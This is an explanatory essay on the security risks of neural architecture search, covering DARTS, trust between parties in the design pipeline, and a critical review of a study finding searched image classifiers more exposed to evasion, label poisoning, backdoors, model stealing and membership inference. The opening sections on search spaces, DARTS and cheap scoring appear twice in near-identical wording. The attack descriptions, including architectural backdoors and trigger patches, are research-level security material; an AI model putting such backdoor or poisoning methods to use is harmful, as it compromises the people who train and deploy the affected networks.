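# Security risks of neural architecture search

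## How architecture search works and whom its users must trust

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to find a neural network design that performs well on a given task. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms what it receives using numerical weights set during training. The architecture, meaning the layers and connections without the trained weights, has to exist before training starts. Engineers have traditionally designed it from experience and by trial and error.

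Architecture search dates back to at least the late 1980s, but few people worked on it until 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a method that used reinforcement learning. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of papers since 2020 at more than 1,000. Most methods have three parts: a search space of networks the algorithm may build, a search strategy for choosing which to try next, and a way to score a candidate without training it for days.

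### The search space

People write the search space by hand, usually basing it on successful human-designed networks. In the most popular kind of search space, the algorithm designs only a cell, a small block of operations that the final network repeats many times. Everything around the cell stays fixed.

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search space small enough to count. Its cell has four nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1-by-1 convolution; a 3-by-3 convolution, which slides a small filter of weights across the image; an average over neighbouring values; a skip connection, which passes a layer's input onward unchanged; or "zeroize", which removes the edge. This gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 designs, of which about 6,500 are distinct networks. The fixed skeleton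 stacks the cell five times in each of three stages, so changing one edge alters the finished network in fifteen places.

Dong and colleagues trained every design in the space on three image datasets and published the results, so other researchers could look up a design's accuracy instead of computing it. Training every design is not feasible in larger spaces.

### DARTS, a search by gradient descent

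Early searches worked by training a candidate design, measuring its accuracy and then choosing another. Two of the best early designs took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days to find (one GPU day is a day's work for one graphics processor). In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) reduced this to between 1.5 and 4 GPU days by turning the choice among separate designs into a problem with continuous variables. Much of the later work on NAS, including most of the security research, builds on their method.

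A DARTS cell is a directed graph. Each node holds an intermediate result, such as a processed version of the image, and each edge from node *i* to node *j* applies an operation. A node in the middle of the cell adds up what arrives from all the nodes before it:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\left(x^{(i)}\right)$$

The search has to find the operation for each edge. DARTS starts by putting all eight candidates on every edge at once and mixing their outputs. A number α belongs to each candidate on each edge, and a softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

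$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp\left(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\right)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\left(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\right)}\, o(x)$$

All the α start at zero, so each of the eight operations begins with a share of one eighth. If one α rises to 2 while the others stay at zero, that operation's share grows to about 51%. Because the shares change smoothly, gradient descent (the step-by-step method that trains ordinary weights) can adjust them too.

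Two sets of numbers now need values: the weights *w* inside the operations and the architecture numbers α. DARTS splits the data in half. The training half sets the weights, and the other half, the validation data, judges the architecture:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; L_{val}\left(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

In words, the goal is to find the α with the lowest validation loss, given that the weights are always the best possible ones for that α. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, compare problems of this form to a manufacturer setting a wholesale price while anticipating how many units the retailer will then order. Keeping the training and validation data separate matters. When Liu and colleagues alternated between tuning α and the weights on all the data together, the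 resulting cell did worse than random search, with a test error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Solving the problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in α. DARTS takes a single training step instead and treats the result as if it were the fully trained weights:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

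Here ξ is the step size. The algorithm alternates between updating α with this approximation and updating *w* in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that the procedure converges, but it did converge in their experiments with a suitable ξ. Setting ξ to zero removes the look-ahead, which reduces computation but raises the error from 2.76% to 3.00%.

When the search ends, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming connections of each middle node, with the strongest operation on each, and deletes the rest. It also discards the search weights. The user stacks the resulting cell into a larger network and trains that network from scratch. The search therefore outputs only a wiring diagram. Tampering that affected only the search weights is lost, but any tampering in the wiring passes to whoever trains the network next.

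Random search in the same space reached an error of 3.29%, not far behind DARTS at 2.76%, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of the importance of search space design. Users must therefore also trust whoever writes the list of operations, because that list settles a large part of the outcome before the search begins.

### Scoring candidates cheaply

During the search, DARTS trains one large network, called a supernet, that contains all the candidates. Candidates that share an operation also share its weights, so the computation required grows with the number of operations, while the number of designs grows exponentially. In the NATS-Bench cell, for example, 30 operations (five on each of six edges) produce 15,625 designs. The method assumes that candidates rank in roughly the same order inside the supernet as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite studies for and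 against this assumption and conclude that it is hard to predict where it will hold. They also report that searches of the DARTS type tend to give skip connections too much weight, possibly because skip connections help the supernet to train.

Training-free scores rate candidate designs without training them. The algorithm builds a candidate with random weights, usually passes one small batch of data through it, and computes a number that is supposed to predict how the network will behave once trained. Some of these scores estimate trainability, which is how fast a network's loss falls early in training. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the scoring time at roughly 10 to 700 milliseconds per design, about a hundred-thousandth of the time full training takes.

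There are many of these scores, but their performance is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues found that no single score reliably beats a count of the network's parameters across both kinds of search space they studied, those that vary the network's wiring and those that vary its size. *InTrain* (2026), which proposes its own score, also cites benchmark studies in which many scores correlate with accuracy on some datasets and search spaces but not on others. I think it matters more for security that these methods aim to predict accuracy, so the network they select need not withstand an attacker.

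## How architecture search works and whom its users must trust

Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to find a neural network design that performs well on a given task. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which transforms what it receives using numerical weights set during training. The architecture is the layers and their connections, without the trained weights, and it has to exist before training starts. Engineers have traditionally designed it from experience and by trial and error.

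Architecture search dates back to at least the late 1980s, but it became popular only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a reinforcement learning method in 2017. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2023), reports more than 1,000 papers on the subject since 2020. Most methods have three parts: a search space, which defines the networks the algorithm may build; a search strategy for choosing what to try next; and a way to score a candidate without training it in full.

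### The search space

People usually design the search space by hand, basing it on successful hand-made networks. In the most popular kind, the overall structure of the network is fixed, and the algorithm designs only a cell, a small block of operations that the final network repeats many times.

*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a search space small enough to count. Its cell has four nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1-by-1 convolution, a 3-by-3 convolution (a small filter of weights that slides across the image), an average over neighbouring values, a skip connection (which passes a layer's input onward unchanged), or a "zeroize" operation that removes the edge. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs, but many are equivalent, leaving about 6,500 distinct networks. The fixed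 skeleton stacks the cell five times in each of three stages, so changing one edge alters the finished network in fifteen places.

Dong and colleagues trained every design in the space on three image datasets and published the results, so other researchers could look up a design's accuracy instead of computing it. No one can train every design in the larger spaces, which contain $10^{18}$ or more.

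### DARTS, a search by gradient descent

Early search methods repeatedly picked a candidate design, trained it and measured its accuracy. Two leading designs of that period took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days to find (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced the computation to between 1.5 and 4 GPU days by turning the choice among separate designs into a problem with continuous variables.

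A DARTS cell is a directed graph. Each node holds an intermediate result, such as a processed version of the image, and each edge from node *i* to node *j* applies an operation. A node in the middle of the cell adds up what arrives from all the nodes before it:

$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\left(x^{(i)}\right)$$

The search has to find the operation for each edge. DARTS starts by putting all eight candidates on every edge at once and mixing their outputs. A number α belongs to each candidate on each edge, and a softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to one:

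$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp\left(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\right)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\left(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\right)}\, o(x)$$

All the α start at zero, so each of the eight operations begins with a share of one eighth. If one α rises to 2 while the others stay at zero, that operation's share grows to about 51%. Because the shares change smoothly with the α values, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains ordinary weights) can adjust those values too.

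Two sets of numbers now need values: the weights *w* inside the operations and the architecture numbers α. DARTS splits the data in half. The training half sets the weights, and the other half, the validation data, judges the architecture:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; L_{val}\left(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

The goal is to find the α with the lowest validation loss when the weights are those that training would produce for that α. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) compares problems of this form to a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price while anticipating how many units the retailer will then order. The split between training and validation data matters. When Liu and colleagues tuned α and the weights in turn on all the data together, the resulting cell did worse than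 random search, with a test error of 4.16% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

Solving the problem exactly would mean training the network to completion after every small change in α. DARTS takes a single training step instead and treats the result as if it were the fully trained weights:

$$w^*(\alpha) \approx w - \xi \nabla_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

Here ξ is the step size. The algorithm alternates between updating α using this approximation and updating *w* in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that the procedure converges, though it did in their experiments with a suitable ξ. Setting ξ to zero removes the look-ahead, which reduces computation but raises the error from 2.76% to 3.00%.

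At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the two strongest incoming connections of each middle node, with the strongest operation on each, and deletes the rest. It also discards the search weights. The user stacks the resulting cell into a larger network and trains that network from scratch. Because only the wiring diagram leaves the search, tampering confined to the search weights is lost, but any tampering with the wiring is passed on to whoever trains the network next.

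Random search in the same space reached an error of 3.29%, close to the 2.76% DARTS achieved, and Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters. Users must therefore also trust whoever writes the list of operations, since that choice determines much of the outcome before the search begins.

### Scoring candidates cheaply

During the search, DARTS trains one large network, called a supernet, that contains all the candidates. Candidates that share an operation also share its weights, so the computation grows with the number of operations while the number of designs grows exponentially. In the NATS-Bench cell, 30 operations (five on each of six edges) cover 15,625 designs. The method relies on the assumption that candidates rank in roughly the same order inside the supernet as they would after separate training. White and colleagues cite studies for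 and against this assumption and think it is hard to predict where it will hold. They also report that DARTS-type searches tend to be biased toward skip connections, possibly because skip connections help the supernet itself to train.

Training-free scores rate a candidate network without training it. The algorithm gives the network random weights, usually passes one small batch of data through it, and computes a number to predict how it will behave once trained. Some of these scores estimate trainability, which is how fast a network's loss falls early in training. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoRA-NAS* that scoring takes roughly 10 to 700 milliseconds per design, about a hundred-thousandth of the time needed for full training.

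These scores predict accuracy only roughly. According to Yang and colleagues, no single score reliably beats a simple count of the network's parameters in both kinds of search space, those that vary the wiring and those that vary the size. *InTrain* (2026), which proposes its own score, likewise cites benchmark studies in which many scores correlate inconsistently with accuracy across datasets or search spaces. The scores try to predict only accuracy, so a design can rank first without any check of how well it resists attack.

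### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Much of today's architecture search works under hardware limits. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of released language models, from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters, for use on a person's own device. Its developers measured candidates on the target hardware, discarded any that exceeded the limits on delay or memory, and ranked the rest by how well they balanced quality, speed and memory use. *Puzzle* (2024) starts from an existing large language model and searches for more efficient versions of its blocks. Two of the resulting models, Nemotron-51B and Nemotron-49B, fit on a single H100 data-centre GPU, and the developers released the first openly. So people can already download models whose designs came from a search.

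Language models have also begun to design networks. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model proposes and codes a first network, then turns it into a scaffold with up to 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each slot. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for the best combination. The system beat published results on 11 of 17 benchmark tasks, though the main comparison uses a single run per task. In tests with other language models, the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable search space.

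*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) presents a more sceptical view of language models as designers, arguing that they struggle to write complex networks that run and that they tend to repeat familiar patterns. Its method extracts reusable modules from arbitrary source code and uses an algorithm to recombine them. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) used a language model to generate 455 architectures absent from their original collection, and they publicly released the code and the generated models.

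This changes who writes the building blocks. In 2018 a handful of researchers chose eight well-known operations, but now the author of a block may be a language model or a stranger whose code a program collected. In principle, this creates more opportunities for tampering, though these papers are about accuracy and do not demonstrate an attack.

### The attacks in question

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, the study that first compared searched and hand-designed networks across a range of attacks, tested five kinds:

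- **Evasion.** The attacker makes a small change to an input at the time of use, often too small for a person to notice, and the network gives a wrong output.
- **Poisoning.** The attacker corrupts what a training run learns from. In a search, the term also covers corrupting what the algorithm chooses from, such as the list of operations.
- **Backdoor.** The network behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, for instance a small patch in the corner of an image, and then gives the output the attacker wants.
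- **Functionality stealing.** The attacker sends many queries to someone else's model and trains a copy on the answers. The copy need not have the same architecture or weights.
- **Membership inference.** The attacker works out whether a particular record, say one patient's scan, was in the training data. The attack exploits the fact that models tend to do better on examples they have trained on.

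Poisoning is a two-level problem, like DARTS. The attacker chooses bad examples by predicting the weights that training on them will produce, and DARTS chooses an architecture using an estimate of its trained weights. Poisoning an architecture search adds a third level, because the attacker must also predict how the bad examples will affect the search.

### Who has to trust whom

Few users run a search themselves if they can download a good design. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the prohibitive cost of NAS. The attack it describes relies on users downloading designs. The attacker publishes only an architecture, and the victim trains it on clean data.

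The compute needed for a search is a weaker reason not to run one than it used to be. Liu and colleagues spent 4 GPU days finding their DARTS cell and 12 GPU days training the ImageNet network they made from it. Training-free scores take even less compute. Compute remains a better explanation for large language models, where even running each candidate takes a lot of it. But habit probably matters as much. White and colleagues note that researchers and practitioners typically begin a new task with the best existing design, and a design often carries over well. The DARTS cell, found on CIFAR-10, had an error of 26.7% on the much larger ImageNet collection, against 26.0% for a cell that took 2,000 GPU days to find.

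Because designs are reused, one design can pass between several parties. The table follows the pipeline's steps and is an inference from how NAS works, not an established taxonomy.

| Party | What it could alter | What the next party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the search space | The operations on offer, the permitted connections, the fixed skeleton | The operator of the search can read all the code |
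| Data supplier | Examples and labels, in both the training and the validation half | The operator has every example, but far too many to check by eye |
| Operator of the search | The scoring rule, the starting point, the choice of winner | The publisher receives a design and a claimed accuracy, and sees the rejected candidates only if the operator shares them |
| Publisher of the architecture | The design, its code, and the account of its origin | The trainer can read the wiring but cannot tell from it how the search ran |
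| Trainer | The weights and the training data | The deployer can inspect and test the model, or only query it if the trainer keeps the file |
| Deployer | The inputs that reach the model and the detail of its answers | Users and outsiders see outputs |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. A company that runs its own search on its own data with a standard list of operations has to worry only about the author of that list and outsiders who send inputs or queries. A company that downloads a cell has to trust the first four parties but deals directly with only one. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a design came from and how it was produced, would remove part of the need for that trust. Without it, the trainer can rely only on the publisher's word and its own tests.

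### Evidence of use where security matters

How much these risks matter depends on where people use searched networks. In a 2021 study, Pang and colleagues wrote of a "surging popularity in security-sensitive applications" and gave cyber-security, finance and healthcare as examples. They offered this as motivation, and their introduction names no deployed system. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* repeats the claim a year later and cites only the earlier study for it, so the two papers count as one unsupported claim.

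Benchmarks provide some evidence of architecture search in these fields, but it is inconclusive. One of Jeong and colleagues' tasks was classifying heart recordings, where their searched network had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.28 for a design by experts. That is a tiny difference from a single run, and a test on a public dataset does not show that hospitals use the network. There may well be examples in intrusion detection, malware detection and credit scoring, but these two papers are not enough to support the claim that architecture search is widely used in such fields. The exposure is better documented for general-purpose models such as LFM2 and Nemotron, whose developers do not control every use of them.

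### What a hand-designed network would not have

Most of the dangers above are not specific to NAS. An attacker can evade, poison, copy or backdoor a hand-designed network, and an engineer can publish a malicious architecture without using search. A vulnerability in a searched network is therefore weak evidence of a risk from NAS unless researchers compare that network with a hand-designed one under the same conditions.

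NAS could create or increase these risks, compared with designing a network by hand, in three ways. First, scoring methods that use little compute may favor networks that are easier to attack, as the 2021 comparison found, even with no attacker involved in the design. Second, someone could corrupt the data or building blocks used in the search before a network exists. Third, an attacker can search for a network with a built-in weakness and publish the result. The first possibility is the most awkward for ordinary users, because it would affect even people who trusted only their own search algorithm.

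## Why fast scoring can favour networks that are easier to attack

A search that scores candidates before they finish training tends to pick networks that learn quickly. Pang and colleagues argued at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022 that these networks are also easier to attack. They measured five attacks on searched and hand-designed networks, and the searched networks were fairly consistently more vulnerable. Their explanation for this gap is plausible but less well supported than the gap itself, partly because they never varied learning speed on its own.

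### The networks compared

The study covers ten NAS methods. Nine search for designs using strategies such as evolution (AmoebaNet), reinforcement learning (NASNet) and gradient descent (DARTS and several of its descendants). The tenth, a baseline, draws designs at random from the search space. Oprea (2023), in *Seminar in Computer Security*, counts only nine methods, which makes sense if a random draw is not a search. The seven hand-designed networks include standard ones such as ResNet, DenseNet and VGG.

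Pang and colleagues trained all of these networks with the same recipe on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, and ImageNet32, which has small images from 60 ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy, or accuracy on unmodified inputs, hardly differs on CIFAR-10, ranging from 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed networks and from 96.7% to 97.2% for those found by search. It differs more on ImageNet32, where the ranges are 62.3% to 73.9% and 72.2% to 76.8%, so CIFAR-10 is better for comparing how easily the two groups can be attacked.

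All five attacks target a finished architecture, either during training or once it is in use, and none interferes with the search.

### Evasion

For most of the evasion tests, Pang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard attack for someone who has a copy of the model. The attacker computes how the network's loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the harmful direction, and repeats:

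$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \eta \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

Here η is the step size, *y* is the correct label, and Π keeps each pixel's change within the attacker's limit. To steer the network towards a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces *y* with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The main test used 1,000 images per dataset and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In the easy case, the attacker tried to make the network choose the class it had ranked second, and in the hard case, the class it had ranked last. On CIFAR-10, attacks on the searched networks succeeded more than 90% of the time in the easy case and more than 75% of the time in the hard case. The hand-designed networks resisted better, but the axes of the CIFAR-10 plot that Pang and colleagues published start at 60%, so attacks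 still succeeded more than half the time against most of them.

The attacks were short, with three steps in the easy case and seven in the hard one, and each step changed a pixel by two levels. A short attack mostly measures how fast an attacker makes progress, so a network could do badly on it and still be no weaker than its rivals against a hundred-step attack. In another test, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the attacker could change each pixel by 3 to 12 levels. The hand-designed networks resisted attack better throughout, but the gap shrank as the allowed change grew and the attack success rate for both groups approached 100%.

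The searched networks were also more vulnerable when the attacker could only send queries and had to estimate the gradient from 400 of them per step. The gap appeared mainly in the hard case, where success rates were far lower for all networks and the plot's scale stops at about 30%.

Pang and colleagues also checked whether the same images fooled many networks. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven of the searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. They took this as a hint of a common cause. The comparison is uneven, though, because the plot included nine searched networks but only seven hand-designed ones, so an image had to fool every hand-designed network to reach seven. The searched networks also repeat cells in a similar template, whereas the hand-designed ones come from several families, so some shared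 weakness among the searched networks would be likely whatever the scoring method.

### Poisoned labels and backdoors

In the poisoning test, Pang and colleagues assigned random labels to between 0% and 40% of the training images and measured how much clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels poisoned, the searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more than the hand-designed ones. The difference grew with the share of poisoned labels.

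Random labels are a mild form of poisoning, closer to careless data collection than to a skilled attack. A skilled attacker would choose the most damaging examples, as the study's formal definition of the attack assumes. The results are averages over each group, so they don't show how any one design behaves. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data) instead of the usual 600, which may matter because a fast learner has more time to fit the wrong labels.

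The backdoor test used TrojanNN, an attack in which the attacker designs the trigger and the altered model together. The attacker picks a few neurons inside the network, designs a small patch to activate them, and trains the network to respond to that patch. In this test, the patch was 3 by 3 pixels and mostly transparent. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost every time against most of the networks found by architecture search and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by less than 3 percentage points.

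However, the searched networks were only slightly easier to attack than the hand-designed ones. In Pang and colleagues' plots for all three datasets, the success-rate axis starts at 90% or higher, so attacks on the hand-designed networks nearly always succeeded too. The gap was clearer when the attacker used only one neuron. With more neurons, the success rates converged, but the difference in accuracy lost on clean inputs tended to grow. Avoiding search would therefore give little protection against this attack.

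### Stealing and membership inference

In the functionality-stealing test, Pang and colleagues scored the stolen copy by the cross-entropy between its predictions and the victim's. A lower value means a closer match and therefore a more successful attack. When the copy and the victim shared an architecture, the attack worked better against searched networks on all three datasets. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results after 8,000 queries when the attacker had to choose an architecture without knowing the victim's.

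| Victim | Copy uses ResNet | Copy uses DenseNet | Copy uses DARTS | Copy uses ENAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (hand-designed) | 1.286 | 1.509 | 1.377 | 1.455 |
| DenseNet (hand-designed) | 1.288 | 1.245 | 1.231 | 1.381 |
| DARTS (searched) | 1.272 | 1.115 | 1.172 | 1.125 |
| ENAS (searched) | 1.259 | 1.050 | 1.115 | 1.151 |

Both searched victims have lower numbers than both hand-designed ones in every column, but the size of the difference varies. A thief using ResNet does about equally well against all four victims, with only 0.029 between best and worst, while for a thief using DenseNet the spread is 0.459.

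Cross-entropy is also a flawed measure of theft because it adds the uncertainty in the victim's own answers to the distance between victim and copy. More confident answers from the victim therefore lower the cross-entropy even if the copy is no closer, which could account for some of the smaller differences.

In the membership inference test, the attacker saw only the network's predicted label, not its confidence. The attacker estimated how far an image was from the nearest point where the label would change, and used that distance to guess whether the network had been trained on the image. Pang and colleagues scored the guesses by AUC, the chance of telling a training image from a new one when given one of each, so random guessing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the average AUC was more than 0.05 higher for the searched networks than for the hand-designed ones, which were close to 0.5. But the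 attack on the DARTS network scored only 0.562 on CIFAR-10, a small leak in absolute terms, and the hand-designed networks leaked more on ImageNet32 than on the other two datasets.

The training method can also change how the networks compare. Pang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 networks on attacked images, a common defence called adversarial training. DARTS was then about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed networks, while DrNAS, one of its descendants, did worse on both. A ranking made with ordinary training is therefore of little use to someone who plans to use adversarial training.

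### From early scoring to an easier target

The proposed cause starts with the shortcuts that searches use to score candidates. DARTS uses a single training step, and AmoebaNet's search trains each candidate for only a few epochs. A network whose loss falls quickly therefore scores well, even if a slower one would have overtaken it with more training.

In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) give good evidence that searches favour networks that learn fast, even when the search space contains better ones. They took cells found by popular search methods, rewired the connections at random while keeping the operations, and trained both the originals and the variants. The original DARTS cell converged faster and more steadily than its rewired versions, one of which failed to train at all at ten times the default learning rate.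 Yet for nearly every cell they examined, at least one rewired variant ended up more accurate than the original.

Pang and colleagues then claim that fast learners have two properties that also help an attacker. The first is a smooth loss surface. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, and on a smooth surface that slope changes slowly as the weights *w* change:

$$\|\nabla F(w) - \nabla F(w')\| \le L\,\|w - w'\|$$

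*F* is the loss, and a smaller *L* means a smoother surface. A training step follows the slope at its starting point, so it works better if the slope changes little over the step. Because *L* is difficult to measure directly, Pang and colleagues plot the loss around a trained network as the weights move in two random directions. The published plots show flatter surfaces for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet, and they report the same pattern in the other networks.

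The second property is low gradient variance. Training estimates the gradient *g* from a small batch of examples, so the estimate changes from batch to batch. The variance is its average squared distance from its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|g - \mathbb{E}[g]\|_2^2\right]$$

Before training, the variance was more than 100 times lower for the searched networks than for the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew for the searched networks but barely changed for the hand-designed ones.

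An attacker also needs gradients. An evasion attack follows them step by step. An attacker with only query access has to estimate them, which takes fewer queries if the surface is smooth. The label-only membership attack also uses estimated gradients to move along the boundary between two classes. For model stealing, the argument is that a simpler surface is easier to copy from a limited number of answers. Pang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a mixture of evasion and poisoning and omit a detailed analysis for lack of space.

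### The convergence bound

For poisoning, Pang and colleagues rely on a mathematical result about how closely a network fits its data. It limits the expected difference between the loss after *T* training steps and the lowest possible loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(w_{out}) - F(w^*)\right] \le \frac{\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\eta_t - L\eta_t^2\right)}$$

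The numerator is the squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones, plus the noise that builds up over the steps, where σ² is an upper bound on the gradient variance. The denominator is roughly the total progress the steps can make, and a rough surface (a large *L*) reduces it. Lower variance or a smoother surface therefore brings the guaranteed loss closer to the minimum.

In a made-up example with 100 steps of size 0.1, a squared starting distance of 1, *L* = 1 and σ² = 1, the bound is 2/19, or about 0.105. Cutting the variance a hundredfold lowers the bound only to about 0.053, because the starting distance has not changed. Raising *L* to 10 with the original variance increases the bound to 0.2.

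The argument is that a network which fits its training data more closely also fits the poisoned part more closely, and so does worse on clean test data. This is a sensible explanation of the random-label results, but the bound does not prove it. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) proves this version of the bound only for convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. Pang and colleagues leave out that condition, and neural networks do not meet it. For nonconvex problems, Ghadimi and Lan show only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen where the loss is still far above its minimum.

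Even where the bound holds, it is only an upper limit on the loss, so a network with a lower bound than another can still end up with a higher loss.

### Wide, shallow cells and skip connections

Pang and colleagues trace the preference for fast learners to two visible features of the cells. Depth is the number of connections on the longest path from a cell's input to its output. Width is the combined width of the middle nodes that take data from the inputs, given here in multiples of *c*, the width of one node. Their table covers the nine searched designs:

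| Design | Depth | Width | Skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet | 4 | 3*c* | 2 |
| DARTS | 3 | 3*c* | 3 |
| DrNAS | 4 | 2*c* | 1 |
| ENAS | 2 | 5*c* | 2 |
| NASNet | 2 | 5*c* | 1 |
| PC-DARTS | 2 | 4*c* | 1 |
| PDARTS | 4 | 2*c* | 2 |
| SGAS | 3 | 2*c* | 1 |
| SNAS | 2 | 4*c* | 4 |

The link between cell shape and learning speed is well supported. Shu and colleagues found that wider and shallower cells converged faster and had smoother loss surfaces and less noisy gradients. They also proved matching results for a simplified cell with only linear operations, but they did not test any attacks.

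The link between cell shape and vulnerability is less convincing. ENAS, NASNet, PC-DARTS and SNAS are as shallow as a cell can be, but DrNAS and PDARTS have a depth of 4, and the maximum for a cell with four middle nodes is 5. "Wide and shallow" is therefore a poor description of those two. If depth protected a network, they should have been noticeably harder to attack, but Pang and colleagues report that the searched networks are similarly vulnerable, particularly on CIFAR-10. This suggests examining features that all nine share, such as the template that repeats the cells or the type of convolution.

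The case against skip connections is even weaker. Pang and colleagues suggest that searches pick too many of them because they speed up early learning, and that this helps attackers because skip connections carry gradients cleanly through the network. But when Shu and colleagues kept a cell's wiring and replaced its operations at random, it converged at nearly the same speed. A preference for networks that learn quickly would therefore do little to favour skip connections over other operations, although they may still have an advantage inside a supernet.

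The numbers of skip connections in the table are also modest. A cell with four middle nodes has eight connections to fill, and picking at random, with equal odds, from the study's nine operations other than "zero" would produce about one skip connection on average. Four of the nine designs have exactly one. DenseNet, one of the hand-designed networks that did better, uses skip connections to join all of its layers.

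The study's closest thing to an experiment on these causes is a set of modified DARTS cells that were deeper or had fewer skip connections. These cells resisted most of the attacks better, but poisoned labels harmed them more.

### Weak points in the explanation

Most of the support for smoothness concerns the weights, but an evasion attacker changes the input. Pang and colleagues offer a theorem to connect the two. If each layer's weights are normalised, according to the theorem, a loss that is smooth in the weights with constant *L* is smooth in the input with constant *L*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of input values. The proof fails as printed because it requires the absolute values in each row of the first layer's weight matrix to add up to at most 1/√*n*. Normalisation makes the squares in each row add up to 1, so the absolute values add up to at least 1.

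Plots of the loss around randomly chosen inputs look smoother for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. But the plots show how the loss changes in random directions, so they can miss the direction that raises it most, which is the one an attacker looks for.

There is also a respectable argument that smoothness protects a network. For a smooth loss, Ghadimi and Lan use a standard inequality that, applied to an input *x* and a small change δ, reads:

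$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)\cdot\delta + \frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

A smaller *L* makes the gradient a better guide for the attacker, but it also lowers the maximum damage that a change of a given size can do. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes AdvRush, a search method that favours networks with a smoother loss around the input because its developers, Mok and colleagues, found such networks more robust. The two positions may be compatible, since a smoother loss could help an attacker who takes three to seven steps and hinder one who takes many. The 2022 study did not run the longer attacks needed to test this.

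The hundredfold gap in gradient variance is between untrained networks, but evasion, model stealing and membership inference all target trained ones. An attacker with a copy of the model can also compute the exact gradient for a given image, so noise between training batches does not directly affect the attack. That noise is more relevant to poisoning, which works through training.

The measure also depends on the scale of the gradients. If every gradient in a network were ten times smaller, their variance would be 100 times lower, although they would be just as noisy relative to their size. Pang and colleagues define the variance in absolute terms, so part of the gap may reflect the gradients' size rather than their reliability.

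The random baseline should have been the most useful check, because its networks come from the same search space but were not selected by score. They should be harder to attack than the searched networks if early scoring causes the weakness, and about equally weak if the building blocks cause it. For backdoors and membership inference, Pang and colleagues note that random sampling stands apart from the cluster of searched networks, which supports their explanation. But random sampling is a single entry in each plot that includes it, and it is missing from both the gradient-variance plot and their published table of cells, so readers cannot check whether the randomly drawn networks had noisier gradients or deeper cells, as the explanation predicts.

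This evidence is correlational, because it compares two groups of networks that differ in many ways, including their operations and overall layout. Pang and colleagues write only that smoothness and low variance "may account for" the vulnerability. They also acknowledge that they studied only cell-based search spaces and mainly searches by gradient descent, and that they do not know whether robustness, accuracy and fast search fundamentally conflict.

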